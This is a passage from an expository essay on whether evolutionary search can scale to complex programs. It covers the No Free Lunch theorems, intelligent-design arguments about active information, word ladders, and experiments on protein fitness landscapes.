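Evolution lost to random search in the two easier versions and won by a factor of about 30 in the hardest. A larger population helped in the easiest version, where evolution needed only 18 generations of 80 programs, but that is still 1,440 programs, more than random search would test. So Friedberg's method compared poorly with chance partly because his problems were tiny. When good programs are common, random search finds one quickly, and the time evolution spends on relatives of its early candidates is mostly wasted. Real and colleagues also found that evolution's lead grew as good programs became rarer.

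Lenat's diagnosis holds up better on how fast the number of generations grows as tasks get harder. A hand-written program for the hardest version of the sorting task is four times as long as one for the easiest, and evolution needed 144 times as many generations. The number of generations therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 for each extra instruction. At that rate, a task that needed 100 instructions would take more than 10²⁵ generations. This figure is extrapolated from two versions of one task, so it illustrates exponential growth and is not a forecast.

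Stimpson found that the number of generations evolution needed rose roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the density of working programs. When he increased the number of variables from 2 to 20 in the easiest version, working programs became about 620 times rarer and evolution needed 44 times as many generations. The square root of 620 is about 25, so the actual growth was somewhat steeper than this rule implies. Evolution is much faster than random search, but the time it needs still grows exponentially with program length. If each extra instruction makes working programs ten times rarer, 20 more instructions multiply the time needed by 10²⁰ for random search and by 10¹⁰ for evolution. For the same increase in time, evolution can add about twice as many instructions.

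### Why density is not the whole story

The middle and bottom rows of the table don't fit the square-root rule. Working programs were 80 times rarer in the bottom row, yet evolution needed only slightly more generations. Stimpson suggested that the compare-and-swap instruction had made loops harder to evolve. A loop took five instructions to build, while a single compare-and-swap immediately improved the order of a list, on average. A mutation could therefore raise a program's score by replacing a nearly finished loop with a compare-and-swap.

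Density mattered even less in a problem where the search could improve each part separately. Stimpson used "programs" that were lists of numbers from 1 to 2,000, scored by how many of the numbers had reached 2,000. With two numbers, 1 candidate in 4 million is perfect, and evolution took about 22,700 generations to find it. With ten numbers, only 1 in 10³³ is perfect, but the search took only 12 times as long. The number of generations grew roughly as n log n, where n is the number of parts, as it does in OneMax.

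The parts of a program usually depend on one another. A loop is useless without something to repeat, and an instruction that compares two numbers is useless until another instruction acts on the result. Clegg points out that when elements can affect one another, the search space grows exponentially with their number. Such interactions are hardest to avoid in programs, which the early researchers were trying to evolve.

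The choice of building blocks also matters. In a second set of experiments, Stimpson evolved tree-shaped programs to compute parity, which is whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. The exclusive-or operation (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, suits this task well. With XOR available, a population of 1,000 programs typically solved the four-bit problem for all 16 inputs in five generations. With only AND, OR and NOT, it took 34 generations to get 11 of the 16 right, although a program that always gives the same answer gets 8 right. A person can build XOR from four of those simpler operations, but a partly built XOR did little to raise a program's score. Letting programs define their own subroutines, an idea Koza had championed, made little difference on problems of this size, reducing the median for five-bit parity from 36 generations to 32.

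### Who supplies the stepping stones

Rewarding more of the intermediate steps can guide the search, but it often defeats the purpose of using evolution, as Toffoli (2000) explains in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*. Suppose an engineer wants to evolve a camera. If the score depends only on whether the object takes pictures, the search gets no guidance until it has assembled a lens, a shutter, a light-tight box and a way to move the film. To guide it earlier, the engineer must reward suitable intermediate designs in a suitable order, which requires knowing what a camera might look like and how to make one. An evolutionary method is worthwhile only if writing the score takes much less knowledge than designing the object.

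Toffoli adds that evolution has an easier task than an engineer because it doesn't have to produce a particular result. Nothing required it to make the cheetah fast, and stealth or a different metabolism might have served as well. An engineer who insists on a camera gives up all the other successful outcomes. This is a good reason not to expect a search with a fixed target, such as a particular program, to perform as well as nature.

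Mutations are also less likely to change a program's score when the program is larger. William Langdon, a genetic programming researcher at University College London, found that most mutations in deep programs have no visible effect, because many operations discard information. If one input to an AND is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is. When the inputs are random, a change therefore gets through a single AND half the time and through a chain of 20 about once in a million cases. A search that tests programs on a few hundred examples would nearly always give the mutant and its parent the same score. Schützenberger expected mutated programs to jam, but a very deep program is more likely to keep running with the same output, and selection is just as ineffective when mutants score the same as their parents.

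Lenat proposed changing the mutations instead of the score. He wanted to use rules of thumb, drawn from knowledge of the subject, to choose changes that were likely to make sense together. He also conjectured that DNA had evolved to mutate in this guided way, contrary to the standard view that mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful. The idea is more convincing for software than for DNA. In Stimpson's sorting task, a mutation that inserted a complete loop would replace five separate lucky changes. Giving the search a ready-made loop had a similar effect, reducing the number of generations needed from 30,101 to 242.

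Genetic programming without such help has mostly produced short programs. Researchers commonly test it on introductory programming exercises, which a person can solve in a few lines to a few dozen. Language models can write programs thousands of lines long, but they learn from an immense amount of human code. When researchers use them to propose mutations, they supply the kind of knowledge that Lenat had hoped to write down as rules.

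## Do the No Free Lunch theorems rule out scaling up?

The No Free Lunch theorems do not rule out scaling up. They show that evolutionary search is no better than random search when performance is averaged over every possible way of assigning fitness to candidates. This holds at any problem size, including the small sizes at which evolutionary search has beaten random search in practice. The theorems do establish that a search succeeds only where the fitness landscape suits it. Bartlett's conclusion would follow if suitable landscapes became scarce as problems grew, but that claim needs separate evidence.

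### What Wolpert and Macready proved

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied methods that learn about a problem only by testing candidates and looking at their scores. Evolutionary search, hill climbing and random search all work this way. Let X be the search space and Y the set of possible fitness values. Both must be finite, as they always are on a digital computer. A fitness function f assigns a value from Y to every candidate in X, so N candidates and k values allow kᴺ different fitness functions. For eight-bit strings scored in whole numbers from 0 to 8, there are 9²⁵⁶, or about 10²⁴⁴, possible fitness functions, and OneMax is one of them.

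A search method tests a candidate, sees its score and uses all the scores so far to choose the next candidate, never testing the same one twice. After m tests, a performance measure Φ, such as the best score found, grades the result. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes the central result compactly. For any two methods A and B,

Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, B)

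where E is the expected value and the sum runs over all fitness functions. In words, if every fitness function counts equally, all methods do equally well on average. A climber that always moves to the fittest neighbour does no better than one that always moves to the least fit, and neither beats random search.

The theorems' assumption that no candidate is tested twice slightly favours evolutionary search. Whitley and Watson, in *Complexity Theory and the No Free Lunch Theorem*, note that a search which concentrates on one region is more likely to repeat tests. If those repeats counted, such a search would do worse than a random search that keeps a list of what it has tried.

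### A proof with three candidates

Suppose there are three candidates, a, b and c, and each scores 0 or 1, so there are eight possible fitness functions. One method always tests a, then b, then c. An adaptive method tests b first, then tests a if b scored 1 or c if b scored 0.

| Fitness of a, b, c | Scores seen in fixed order | Scores seen by adaptive method |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
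| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The last two columns contain the same eight sequences in a different order, and any method would produce these eight. If you know a method's rule and the sequence of scores, you can work out which candidate each score belongs to, and so recover the fitness function. Two different functions therefore never produce the same sequence, so the eight functions must produce all eight possible sequences.

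So no method can have a better average. Six of the eight sequences have a 1 in the first two places, so every method has a 3/4 chance of finding a 1 within two tests. The fixed order fails on 0, 0, 1, where the adaptive method succeeds, and the reverse happens on 1, 0, 0. *Simulation of biological evolution and the NFL theorems* (Meester, 2009) calculates the same 3/4 average for random search on this toy problem. The same proof works for N candidates and k values, where there are kᴺ functions and kᴺ sequences.

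The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2007), gives an even shorter proof. Picking a fitness function at random, with all equally likely, is the same as rolling a die separately for each candidate's score. The next score is a fresh roll whatever the search has seen so far, so it makes no difference which candidate the search picks. He compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled deck spread face down on a table, where no order of turning over the cards is better than another.

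### Bartlett's inference

Bartlett inferred from the theorems that the Google researchers' success was no reason to expect success on larger problems. He told Mind Matters that a universally good search is like a perpetual motion machine, but that the case against the search is more solid because it rests on mathematics alone.

He is right that success so far does not guarantee future success. Wolpert and Macready warn against generalising from a few sample problems. Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search methods. Smith's methods have usually beaten Jones's. One forecaster predicts that Smith will keep winning, and another predicts that Jones will start to win. The two forecasters do equally well when averaged over all possible worlds, even if Jones always uses random search. Preferring the first forecaster requires some assumption about what the world is like.

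But the same reasoning doesn't support a forecast of failure, because there are no better grounds for expecting a flip. The proof doesn't assume that a computer does the choosing, so the reasoning also applies to people, although Bartlett suggested that a universally good search would have to run on something that isn't a computer. Wolpert extends the argument to scientists who infer theories from data. An engineer who chooses the next design by looking at how earlier ones performed is also searching in the theorem's sense, so if the theorem ruled out evolving complex AI, it would also rule out inventing it by hand.

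The Google researchers also did not need a search method that works well on every problem. Le hoped to find better learning algorithms, which involves only a small subset of all possible problems, and a method can excel on that subset while doing badly on fitness functions of no practical interest.

The No Free Lunch theorem holds for three candidates as well as for 10¹⁰⁰, so it can't explain why a search would succeed on small problems and fail on large ones. In the AutoML-Zero experiments, evolutionary search outperformed random search on all four regression tasks, and by the most on the hardest. Under the theorem, the two methods perform equally when averaged over all possible problems, so these tasks were unlike the average, and the hardest was the least like it. The theorem gives no reason to expect that trend to reverse.

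### The missing premise about density

Large spaces aren't hard to search under the theorem's own assumption. Suppose a candidate in the top 1% is good enough. Random search without repeats needs an average of 91 draws to find one among 1,000 candidates and almost exactly 100 among a million, and the average stays at 100 in larger spaces. The theorem implies that every other method needs the same number. Erik Tellgren made this point against the use of the theorem in biology. *Intelligent Design Explained*, by the blogger PvM, quotes his conclusion that any search performs fairly well on a random fitness function, regardless of the size of the space.

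The difficulty is that we need something much rarer than the top 1%. In the hardest of the regression tasks, about one program in 10¹² was good enough, and the programs that would make a complex AI must be far rarer. In Häggström's example from biology, there are about 10^1,800,000,000 DNA sequences up to the length of the human genome, and he puts the odds against a random one producing a large animal or plant at somewhere between 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and 10^1,000,000,000 to one.

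Random search fails when solutions become too rare, but evolutionary search fails for that reason only if it has no advantage over random search. Bartlett's argument therefore needs two premises, that solutions become too rare and that evolution has no such advantage. The first is very plausible for complex programs, but it is an observation about programs and does not follow from the theorem. The second follows from the theorem only if fitness is distributed randomly among the candidates.

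### Why real problems escape the average

Whitley and Watson report a later result by Schumacher and colleagues that the theorem holds for a set of equally likely fitness functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that reshuffling any member function's scores among the candidates always gives a function that is also in the set.

A closed set can be small. With three candidates, the functions that assign them the scores (0, 0, 3), (0, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 0) form a closed set, and no search method is better than another at finding the 3 on average across them. These functions follow the all-or-nothing scoring rule from the bit-string example, with the perfect string in an unknown place.

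The OneMax family, by contrast, is not closed under permutation. Suppose that the score of an eight-bit string is the number of bits that match a hidden target. One-flip search works equally well for all 256 possible targets. Closing this set under permutation would mean adding every other way of assigning the same scores to the strings, and there are about 10¹⁸⁹ of those. In nearly all of them, a string with seven correct bits is no more likely than any other to score well, so partial matches no longer guide the search towards the target.

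Closed sets are also rare. With three candidates and two scores, 15 of the 255 possible collections of functions are closed, or about 6%. With four candidates, it is 31 of 65,535, or about 0.05%. Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint proved that the share becomes vanishingly small as the space grows. Whitley and Watson rightly object that this proves less than it seems to, because any particular collection of problems, including the one engineers actually face, is a tiny share of the possible collections. The rarity of closed sets makes it unsurprising if the theorem doesn't apply to real problems, but showing that it doesn't requires facts about those problems.

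One such fact is that real fitness functions have short descriptions. Most of the 10²⁴⁴ ways of scoring eight-bit strings follow no rule and can be specified only by listing all 256 scores. A list for strings of 100 bits would have about 10³⁰ entries, more than any computer could store. A fitness function that someone can run on a problem of that size must therefore follow a more compact rule, which makes it highly unusual among all possible functions.

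Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter have used this kind of preference for simplicity to argue for a free lunch in machine learning, where the aim is to predict unseen data. Wolpert replies that they have simply assumed that functions are more likely if short programs can describe them. He is right that this is an added assumption, but it is hard to avoid for fitness functions that have to run on a computer.

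Simplicity isn't enough, however, because the all-or-nothing rule is extremely simple and evolutionary search is useless on it. Wolpert and Macready make the more general point that the existence of structure doesn't justify choosing a particular method unless the method exploits that kind of structure. Wolpert expresses this as a sum over fitness functions, in which each term is the probability of meeting a function multiplied by how well the method does on it. A method performs well when it does best on the functions most likely to come up.

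The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, shows how such a match can hold at every size. Whitley and Watson note that when the distances are those on an ordinary map, a fast method always finds a trip at most twice as long as the shortest one. The guarantee is the same for ten cities or ten million. It exists because a map constrains which trips can be short, and it would be impossible if the trip lengths could be reshuffled at will.

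A related theorem by Stefan Droste and colleagues is a problem only if we need the very best candidate. For any function on which a search does well, there are a great many slightly altered functions on which it will almost certainly take a long time to find the best candidate. The alteration changes the scores of at most 2^(n/3) of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits, which is about 1,000 out of a billion when n is 30. It adds a new, higher peak among strings that the search hardly ever tries, so the search will usually still find whatever it would have found before.

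### Dembski's argument from biology

Bartlett's inference has a well-known precursor in *No Free Lunch*, a 2002 book by William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design. Dembski argued from the same two premises, that random search could never find the DNA of a complex organism and that, by the theorem, no other search does better on average. He concluded that Darwinian evolution could not produce such organisms unless someone had built the necessary information into the process or the landscape.

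Häggström accepts the first premise but rejects the application of the theorem. If fitness were assigned at random, similar DNA sequences would have unrelated fitness. Changing one letter in a healthy person's genome would be as bad as replacing the whole genome with a random one, which would almost certainly produce no living creature. Since every child is born with mutations, nobody would be alive. Real fitness landscapes are clustered, which means that similar sequences tend to have similar fitness.

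Holloway had encountered this objection long before he commented on AutoML-Zero. In 2011, he wrote that Dembski's critics had in effect accepted that the theorem applied to simple models of evolution. The population geneticist Joe Felsenstein answered him on the evolution blog Panda's Thumb, in *Criticisms of Dembski's No Free Lunch go unnoticed . . . again and again*. Felsenstein pointed out that on the theorem's average landscape, a single mutation does as much damage as mutating every site in the genome at once.

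The same test works for software. If the fitness function were random, a mutated program would be no more likely to work than a program written at random. In the 22 real programs described earlier, a high share of mutations were harmless, which is overwhelming evidence that working programs cluster too.

Wolpert criticised Dembski's argument for a different reason in his review of *No Free Lunch* (2002), calling it "written in jello", too imprecise for anyone to judge right or wrong. Dembski never specified the quantities that the theorems require. Wolpert added that species evolve together and change one another's fitness landscapes, and that recent results indicated the theorems fail in such cases. He also accused biologists of defending their field with slogans about the scientific method. He wrote that there would be a real mystery to explain if Dembski had shown that evolution outperformed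 all but a tiny fraction of alternative searches.

Häggström disagrees with the point about coevolution. He says it is easy to devise a version of the theorem for species that evolve together, and that Wolpert and Macready had already proved one for landscapes that change over time. His own objection is better because it holds for both fixed and changing landscapes, and anyone can check it by comparing the fitness of neighbouring points.

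### Does the programmer have to know the answer?

Meester agrees with Häggström about biology but is sceptical of computer simulations. He argues that when a search finds something very rare, the programmer must have tailored the method to the fitness function "with insight into the future". His example is a search for the word YES among all three-letter strings. A correct first letter earns 1 point, a correct second letter 2 and a correct third letter 4, so a score of 5 means that only the second letter is wrong. The search then keeps the first and third letters and changes the second.

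This search would fail with most other scoring rules, but the programmer doesn't need to know the word. A cruder program that changes one random letter at a time, and undoes any change that lowers the score, takes about 140 tries on average when it starts with three wrong letters. Random search takes 17,576. The crude program finds any other three-letter word just as fast if the scoring changes to match. Its author only has to know that the score rewards letters separately, which is knowledge about a type of landscape rather than a particular answer.

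Evolutionary search could help build complex AI if people need only choose parts and a score that produce stepping stones, because it could then discover things they don't know. It would be pointless if they had to know the answer in advance. The regression tasks in AutoML-Zero came close to requiring that knowledge, while the image experiments were closer to requiring only a suitable choice of parts and score.

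### Active information

Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks later devised a measure of how well a search matches a problem. If p is the chance that random search succeeds in a given number of tries, and q is the chance that the search under study does, the active information is log₂(q/p), in bits. With 1,000 tries each at the 100-bit OneMax problem, one-flip search succeeds more than 99% of the time and random search about 8 times in 10²⁸, so the active information is 90 bits.

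Panda's Thumb's *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009) goes through their calculation for Richard Dawkins's Weasel program, which evolves a line from *Hamlet* by rewarding each correct letter. The result is about 124 bits. On this view, selection transfers information from the shape of the landscape into the genotype rather than creating it, which is a reasonable way to describe what happens. The same calculation converts evolution's lead of 2.9 times on the easiest regression task to 1.5 bits, and its lead of 23,000 times on the hardest to 14.5 bits.

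Active information also gives the scaling objection a more defensible form. If only 1 program in 10¹⁰⁰ is good enough for a task, a trillion tries, the number in one of the AutoML-Zero experiments, provide about 40 of the 332 bits needed. The landscape has to provide the other 292, and a computer a thousand times faster would reduce that by only 10. More computing power alone therefore can't make up for a falling density of solutions. Someone who expects the search to scale has to explain why larger problems will have landscapes that guide it so much better than chance.

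Dembski and Marks went much further. With Winston Ewert, they proved that an average search is no better than random search, and argued that finding a good search is at least as hard as finding the target. Ewert said, for example, that a process biased towards producing birds is at least as improbable as a bird. Marks concluded that the information must ultimately come from an intelligent designer.

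Felsenstein and Tom English accepted the theorems but not the conclusion drawn from them. In Panda's Thumb's *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), Felsenstein explains that the average search does poorly because the average includes "downright crazy searches" that ignore fitness or favor lower fitness. Most of these searches are ruled out once organisms reproduce and their genes affect how well they do so. Physics also helps because forces weaken with distance, so many genes interact only weakly and a small genetic change usually has a limited effect on fitness. Reproduction and ordinary physics can therefore supply active information without a designer.

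In 2015, Ewert conceded that weak long-range interactions should make a landscape "somewhat smoother than random chance" and that this would be "a source of some active information". He did not think it would be enough to account for biology, but added, "I do not have a proof of this", and noted that Felsenstein had not demonstrated the opposite. He also said that the smoothness in existing computer models of evolution came from their designers' purposes, not from physics.

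Nick Matzke's *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument*, on Panda's Thumb, treated this concession as total surrender. It does give up the claim that a landscape better than random must have a designer, but there is still disagreement about how much guidance a landscape provides, which has to be measured. Ewert's doubt carries little weight in biology, because biologists have ample independent evidence that evolution produced complex organisms.

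The No Free Lunch objection carries more weight for software, because Felsenstein's argument from physics does not transfer easily. Molecules interact more weakly the farther apart they are, but the last instruction in a program can depend entirely on a number that the first one stored. Programmers usually limit such dependence by dividing their code into parts that share little. A search that starts from an empty program has no tendency to do this unless its designers build one in or selection happens to favour it.

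## Do the paths between working designs vanish as designs grow?

As English words get longer, the paths between them vanish, because long words have almost no neighbours that are also words. Paths between working proteins remain as proteins grow, because a longer protein can change in more places and a large share of those changes do no harm. The same is true of much existing software and of large neural networks. The loss of paths that Holloway illustrates with word ladders therefore happens in some search spaces but not all.

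### Ladders in English

*The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* recounts that Lewis Carroll published the word-ladder puzzle in 1879, with the example of turning HEAD into TAIL. Each step changes one letter and must produce a word. Holloway gets from CAT to DOG through COT and COG, but no such ladder connects his long words, TRANSMUTATION and PERAMBULATION. He adds in Mind Matters that a player who picks letters at random would do even worse than one who can see the goal.

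He is right about long English words. The table uses words that appear in at least two of twelve dictionaries, plus their inflected forms. Two words are neighbours if they differ by one letter, and a connected group is a set of words joined by ladders.

| Letters | Words | Share in largest connected group | Average neighbours | Average neighbours if scattered at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 642 | 98% | 12.0 | 2.7 |
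| 4 | 2,546 | 95% | 9.0 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 5,122 | 77% | 4.9 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 8,303 | 47% | 2.7 | 0.004 |
| 7 | 11,571 | 19% | 1.7 | 0.0003 |
| 8 | 12,687 | 3% | 0.8 | 0.00001 |
| 12 | 5,067 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

At twelve letters, 82% of words have no neighbour. The pattern does not depend on the choice of dictionary. *Words/Ladder Graph*, an example from the network-analysis library NetworkX, uses a different list of 5,757 five-letter words and also gives an average of 4.9 neighbours. In that list no ladder joins POUND and MARKS, and the shortest one from CHAOS to ORDER takes twelve steps, although only five letters have to change.

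The last column shows how much the structure of English spelling affects the number of neighbours a word has. A five-letter string has 125 one-letter variants, and about 1 in 2,300 strings of that length is a word. If words were scattered at random, each would have 0.05 neighbours on average. The actual average is about 90 times higher, because a string that resembles a word is much more likely than other strings to be one. Without this clustering, even four-letter words would be mostly isolated.

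Clustering also makes density a poor guide to connectedness. Words are about 7,000 times rarer among eight-letter strings than among five-letter strings, yet eight-letter words have about a sixth as many neighbours as five-letter words. Word ladders fail for Holloway's long words because five-letter words average only 4.9 neighbours, so a sixfold drop leaves an average of fewer than one.

### Maynard Smith's condition

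John Maynard Smith, a British evolutionary biologist, had used the same game to defend evolution in 1962, four years before the Wistar meeting. In *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution*, he turned WORD into GENE by way of WORE, GORE and GONE. The words stood for proteins, which are chains of amino acids, and the letters for the 20 common kinds of amino acid. He required every intermediate to work because, if two changes improve a protein together but each one breaks it alone, selection will usually remove the first mutant before the second change arrives.

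Let N be the number of variants that one mutation can produce from a working protein, and f the fraction of them that also work, meaning that they are at least as good as the original in some environment. Maynard Smith's condition is that fN must be greater than 1. Most working proteins then form one connected network, with a few isolated islands outside it. If fN is less than 1, there are only islands. Similarly, a family line can keep growing if its members have more than one child each on average, but it soon dies out if they have fewer than one.

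English follows the rule fairly well. Between seven and eight letters the average number of neighbours falls from 1.7 to 0.8, and the largest group shrinks from 19% of all words to 3%. But the threshold is only approximate. An editor's note to the 1962 essay gives a formula for the proportion p of working proteins that remain out of reach:

p = e^((p − 1)fN)

With an average of 4.9 neighbours per word, the formula predicts that less than 1% of words are stranded, but the true figure for five-letter words is 23%. The formula assumes that a word's neighbours are independent of one another, whereas real words come in families such as BAKER, MAKER and TAKER, whose members are mostly neighbours of one another. A clustered space therefore needs an fN well above 1.

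In *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space* (1970), Maynard Smith applied the condition to an argument by Frank Salisbury. Salisbury had calculated that there are far more possible amino-acid sequences than proteins that could ever have existed, and concluded that useful proteins had a vanishingly small chance of arising by mutation. Maynard Smith replied that a protein of 100 amino acids has about 1,000 one-step variants, so evolution needs only about 1 in 1,000 of them to work. Working proteins could be far rarer than that among all possible sequences, because a one-step variant of a working protein is much more likely to work than a random sequence is.

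He therefore thought that proteins form a connected network, as four-letter words do, rather than small isolated groups like those of eight-letter words. His original reason was that evolution had happened and he could see no other likely way it could have. Holloway rejects that inference, and even those who accept it for proteins cannot extend it to software, because whether software can evolve is the point in dispute. By 1970 Maynard Smith could also cite evidence that many amino-acid substitutions make little or no difference to a protein. That kind of evidence is more useful here because it measures f directly.

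Maynard Smith suggested that evolution cannot reach some useful proteins because they lie outside the connected network, just as it cannot reach wheels or magnets in animals. He also treated the origin of life as a separate problem from the evolution of proteins. Moving along a network depends on fN, but finding a first working sequence depends on how common working sequences are overall. A program search that starts from nothing has to find a first working program and then move from it to others.

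### How many changes a protein tolerates

Experiments put f for proteins hundreds of times above the threshold. According to *Protein Evolution via Amino Acid and Codon Elimination*, a random substitution inactivates one human DNA-repair enzyme about 34% of the time, so 66% of substitutions are harmless or at least survivable. *Random Field Model Reveals Structure of the Protein Recombinational Landscape* gives 54% for beta-lactamase, an enzyme bacteria use to break down penicillin and related antibiotics. *Deep mutational scanning of essential bacterial proteins can guide antibiotic development* found that, in the tested proteins that bacteria cannot live without, about half of the positions accepted all of the other amino acids or all but one.

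Brian Miller of the Biologic Institute, an organisation associated with intelligent design, thinks such figures are too generous. In *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins* (2025), he points out that an unmutated protein is more stable than it needs to be, so it can absorb the first few changes. Proteins that have used up this reserve tolerate about a third of further changes or fewer. Miller cites a survey in which nearly all proteins tolerated, on average, less than 25% of changes, and some as few as 10%. The objection is reasonable, but Maynard Smith's condition would still be met at 10%, because a protein with 1,000 one-step variants would have 100 working neighbours.

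A more serious version of the objection is that damage compounds. From experiments on beta-lactamase, Miller takes the formula

P(n) = e^(−0.104n − 0.019n²)

for the chance that the enzyme still works after n random changes. It gives 5% for ten changes and 0.6% for fourteen, a steeper fall than if each change did its damage independently. Miller infers that nearly all working versions lie within a limited distance of the natural one. But the formula describes untested changes, and testing each one helps here as it does in software. When the experimenters kept only working enzymes after each round and selected strictly, the tolerated share levelled off at about a third, so a lineage could go on changing at a cost of about three tries per step. Miller's boundary also rests on stretching a curve fitted to at most fourteen changes out to about ninety or more, where, as he acknowledges, the curve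 is inaccurate.

When many mutations are harmless, sequences that do the same job form a neutral network, a set of equally fit sequences connected by single mutations. A population can drift across this network without losing fitness, which brings new variants within one mutation. *Adaptive multiscapes* notes that longer sequences, unlike longer English words, are usually more likely to have at least one neutral neighbour, so Maynard Smith's condition may hold very generally.

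A path can exist and still be hard to follow, as Schützenberger insisted. *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* illustrates this with four-letter words. The ladder from WORD to GENE runs through the crowded core of the network, where a mutant usually has other words one letter away. The ladder from OPUS to ARTS follows a narrow path where most mutations produce nonsense. Populations tend to collect in the core, and hardly any would get from OPUS to ARTS.

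### A map of one bacterial gene

Harmless changes let a search continue, but it progresses only when it finds improvements. To find out whether a series of improvements leads to good designs, researchers have to measure the fitness of every candidate in some region of the search space. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) did this in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* for part of a gene in the bacterium *E. coli*. The gene encodes dihydrofolate reductase, an essential enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. The researchers varied nine DNA letters, which specify three successive amino acids, giving 4⁹, or 262,144, possible versions. They estimated the fitness of 99.7% of these by growing the mutants together in the antibiotic and tracking which ones multiplied.

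About 93% of the versions did not work. If the 18,000 or so that did were scattered at random, each would have fewer than two working neighbours on average. The researchers' count of links implies an average of about 18, out of a possible 27. Nearly all the working versions have one of two chemically similar amino acids in the middle position. That requirement rules out most versions, but the six DNA letters outside that position can vary fairly freely, so the working versions remain connected.

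The landscape still had 514 peaks where evolution could get stuck, about as many as a completely random landscape would have, and 408 of them were less fit than the natural gene. Yet when the researchers simulated a million climbs from random starting points, 76.5% ended on one of the 74 high peaks, where resistance to the antibiotic was at least a hundred times that of the natural gene. The successful climbs took fewer than six mutations on average. In a more realistic simulation with competing mutants, 73.1% reached a high peak.

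The climbs succeeded because the low peaks trapped few of them. Rising paths led to a typical low peak from only 28 versions, but to a typical high peak from about 94,000. Counting peaks, the usual measure of ruggedness, would have been misleading here.

The 76.5% success rate excludes non-working versions that had no working neighbour, along with a few other disconnected ones. Together these made up nearly half of the total. If climbs from them counted as failures, the rate would be about 40%. Leaving them out is fair for evolution, which starts from living organisms, but a program search may well start from a non-working program with no working neighbour. The map also covers only three of the protein's 159 amino acids. Papkou and colleagues caution that other regions may behave differently, and a map of one size cannot show how the landscape changes as the region grows.

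### Routes around a valley

Larger designs offer more directions to move in, and some of these can lead around an obstacle. Suppose a protein has amino acids A and B at two positions and would do better with C and D. If CB and AD are both worse than AB, both direct routes are closed, which biologists call reciprocal sign epistasis. But there are 20 amino acids, and perhaps E works with both B and D. The protein can then go from AB to EB to ED to CD, improving at every step.

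Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, looked for such routes in a small protein that binds antibodies. They studied all 160,000 combinations of amino acids at four positions, chosen because changes there interact strongly. Of some 20,000 blocked pairs of changes, more than 40% could be bypassed by using a different amino acid at one of the same two positions along the way. Fewer than 20% could be bypassed by changing a third position and later changing it back.

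The number of possible substitutes at two positions is always 36, but the number of possible detours through a third position grows with the length of the protein. There are 38 such detours when four positions can vary, and there would be 1,026 if all 56 positions in this protein could. Most distant positions probably have too little influence on the blocked pair to open a route, so the number of usable detours will grow more slowly. Detours played no major part in the *E. coli* landscape because short, direct routes were so plentiful.

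Extra directions are not enough if the landscape has no structure. If fitness is random, a candidate with N neighbours has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being a local optimum, since it must be the fittest of N + 1 candidates. For bit strings, that chance falls from 1 in 9 at eight bits to 1 in 101 at 100 bits. But there are so many 100-bit strings that over 10²⁸ of them are local optima, and a hill climber will get stuck at a mediocre one after a few steps.

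Neutral networks make evolution less likely to get trapped. *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* (Srivastava, Louis and Martin, 2026) analyses landscapes in which many sequences produce the same trait and each trait has a random fitness. A whole network is a trap only if no trait along its border is fitter. With 99 other traits on the border, the chance of that is 1 in 100, however unlikely any single sequence is to have a fitter neighbour. The size of these networks and the variety of traits along their borders predict how rugged the landscape will be.

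### How rare working proteins are

Critics of evolution most often cite evidence about density, the fraction of possible sequences that work. In 2004 Douglas Axe, who later worked at the Biologic Institute, estimated that as few as 1 in 10⁷⁷ sequences of about 150 amino acids perform a given function. According to *Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function* (The Panda's Thumb, 2007), he started from a weakened beta-lactamase and randomised four clusters of ten amino acids, keeping the general pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling ones. The fraction of mutants that still worked ranged from about 1 in 3,000 to fewer than 1 in 50,000, depending on the cluster. He converted this into an average tolerance of 0.38 per position, and 0.38¹⁵³ is about 1 in 10⁶⁴. He then adjusted for other patterns and folds that might perform the function, which gave 1 in 10⁷⁷.

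The Panda's Thumb mainly criticizes Axe for choosing a variant that stopped working when slightly warmed, which made it unusually sensitive to mutation. His experiment also could not count unrelated structures that do the same job, and at least one such family exists. Other experiments on known proteins have given estimates from 1 working sequence in 10²⁴ to 1 in 10⁶³. Researchers who screen random sequences usually find a working one among 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵. Miller answers that those screens test for simple abilities, such as sticking to another molecule, and that none has produced an enzyme as exacting as a natural one. Both points have merit, and the fraction of sequences that work as complex enzymes remains very uncertain.

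Even if Axe's estimate is right, we can infer little from it about paths between working sequences. There are about 10¹⁹⁹ sequences of 153 amino acids, so a density of 1 in 10⁷⁷ still leaves 10¹²² that work. His own measurements also imply that a working sequence has many working neighbours. By Maynard Smith's reckoning, a chain of this length has about 1,500 one-step variants. If only a third of them keep the required pattern, a tolerance of 0.38 would give about 190 working neighbours.

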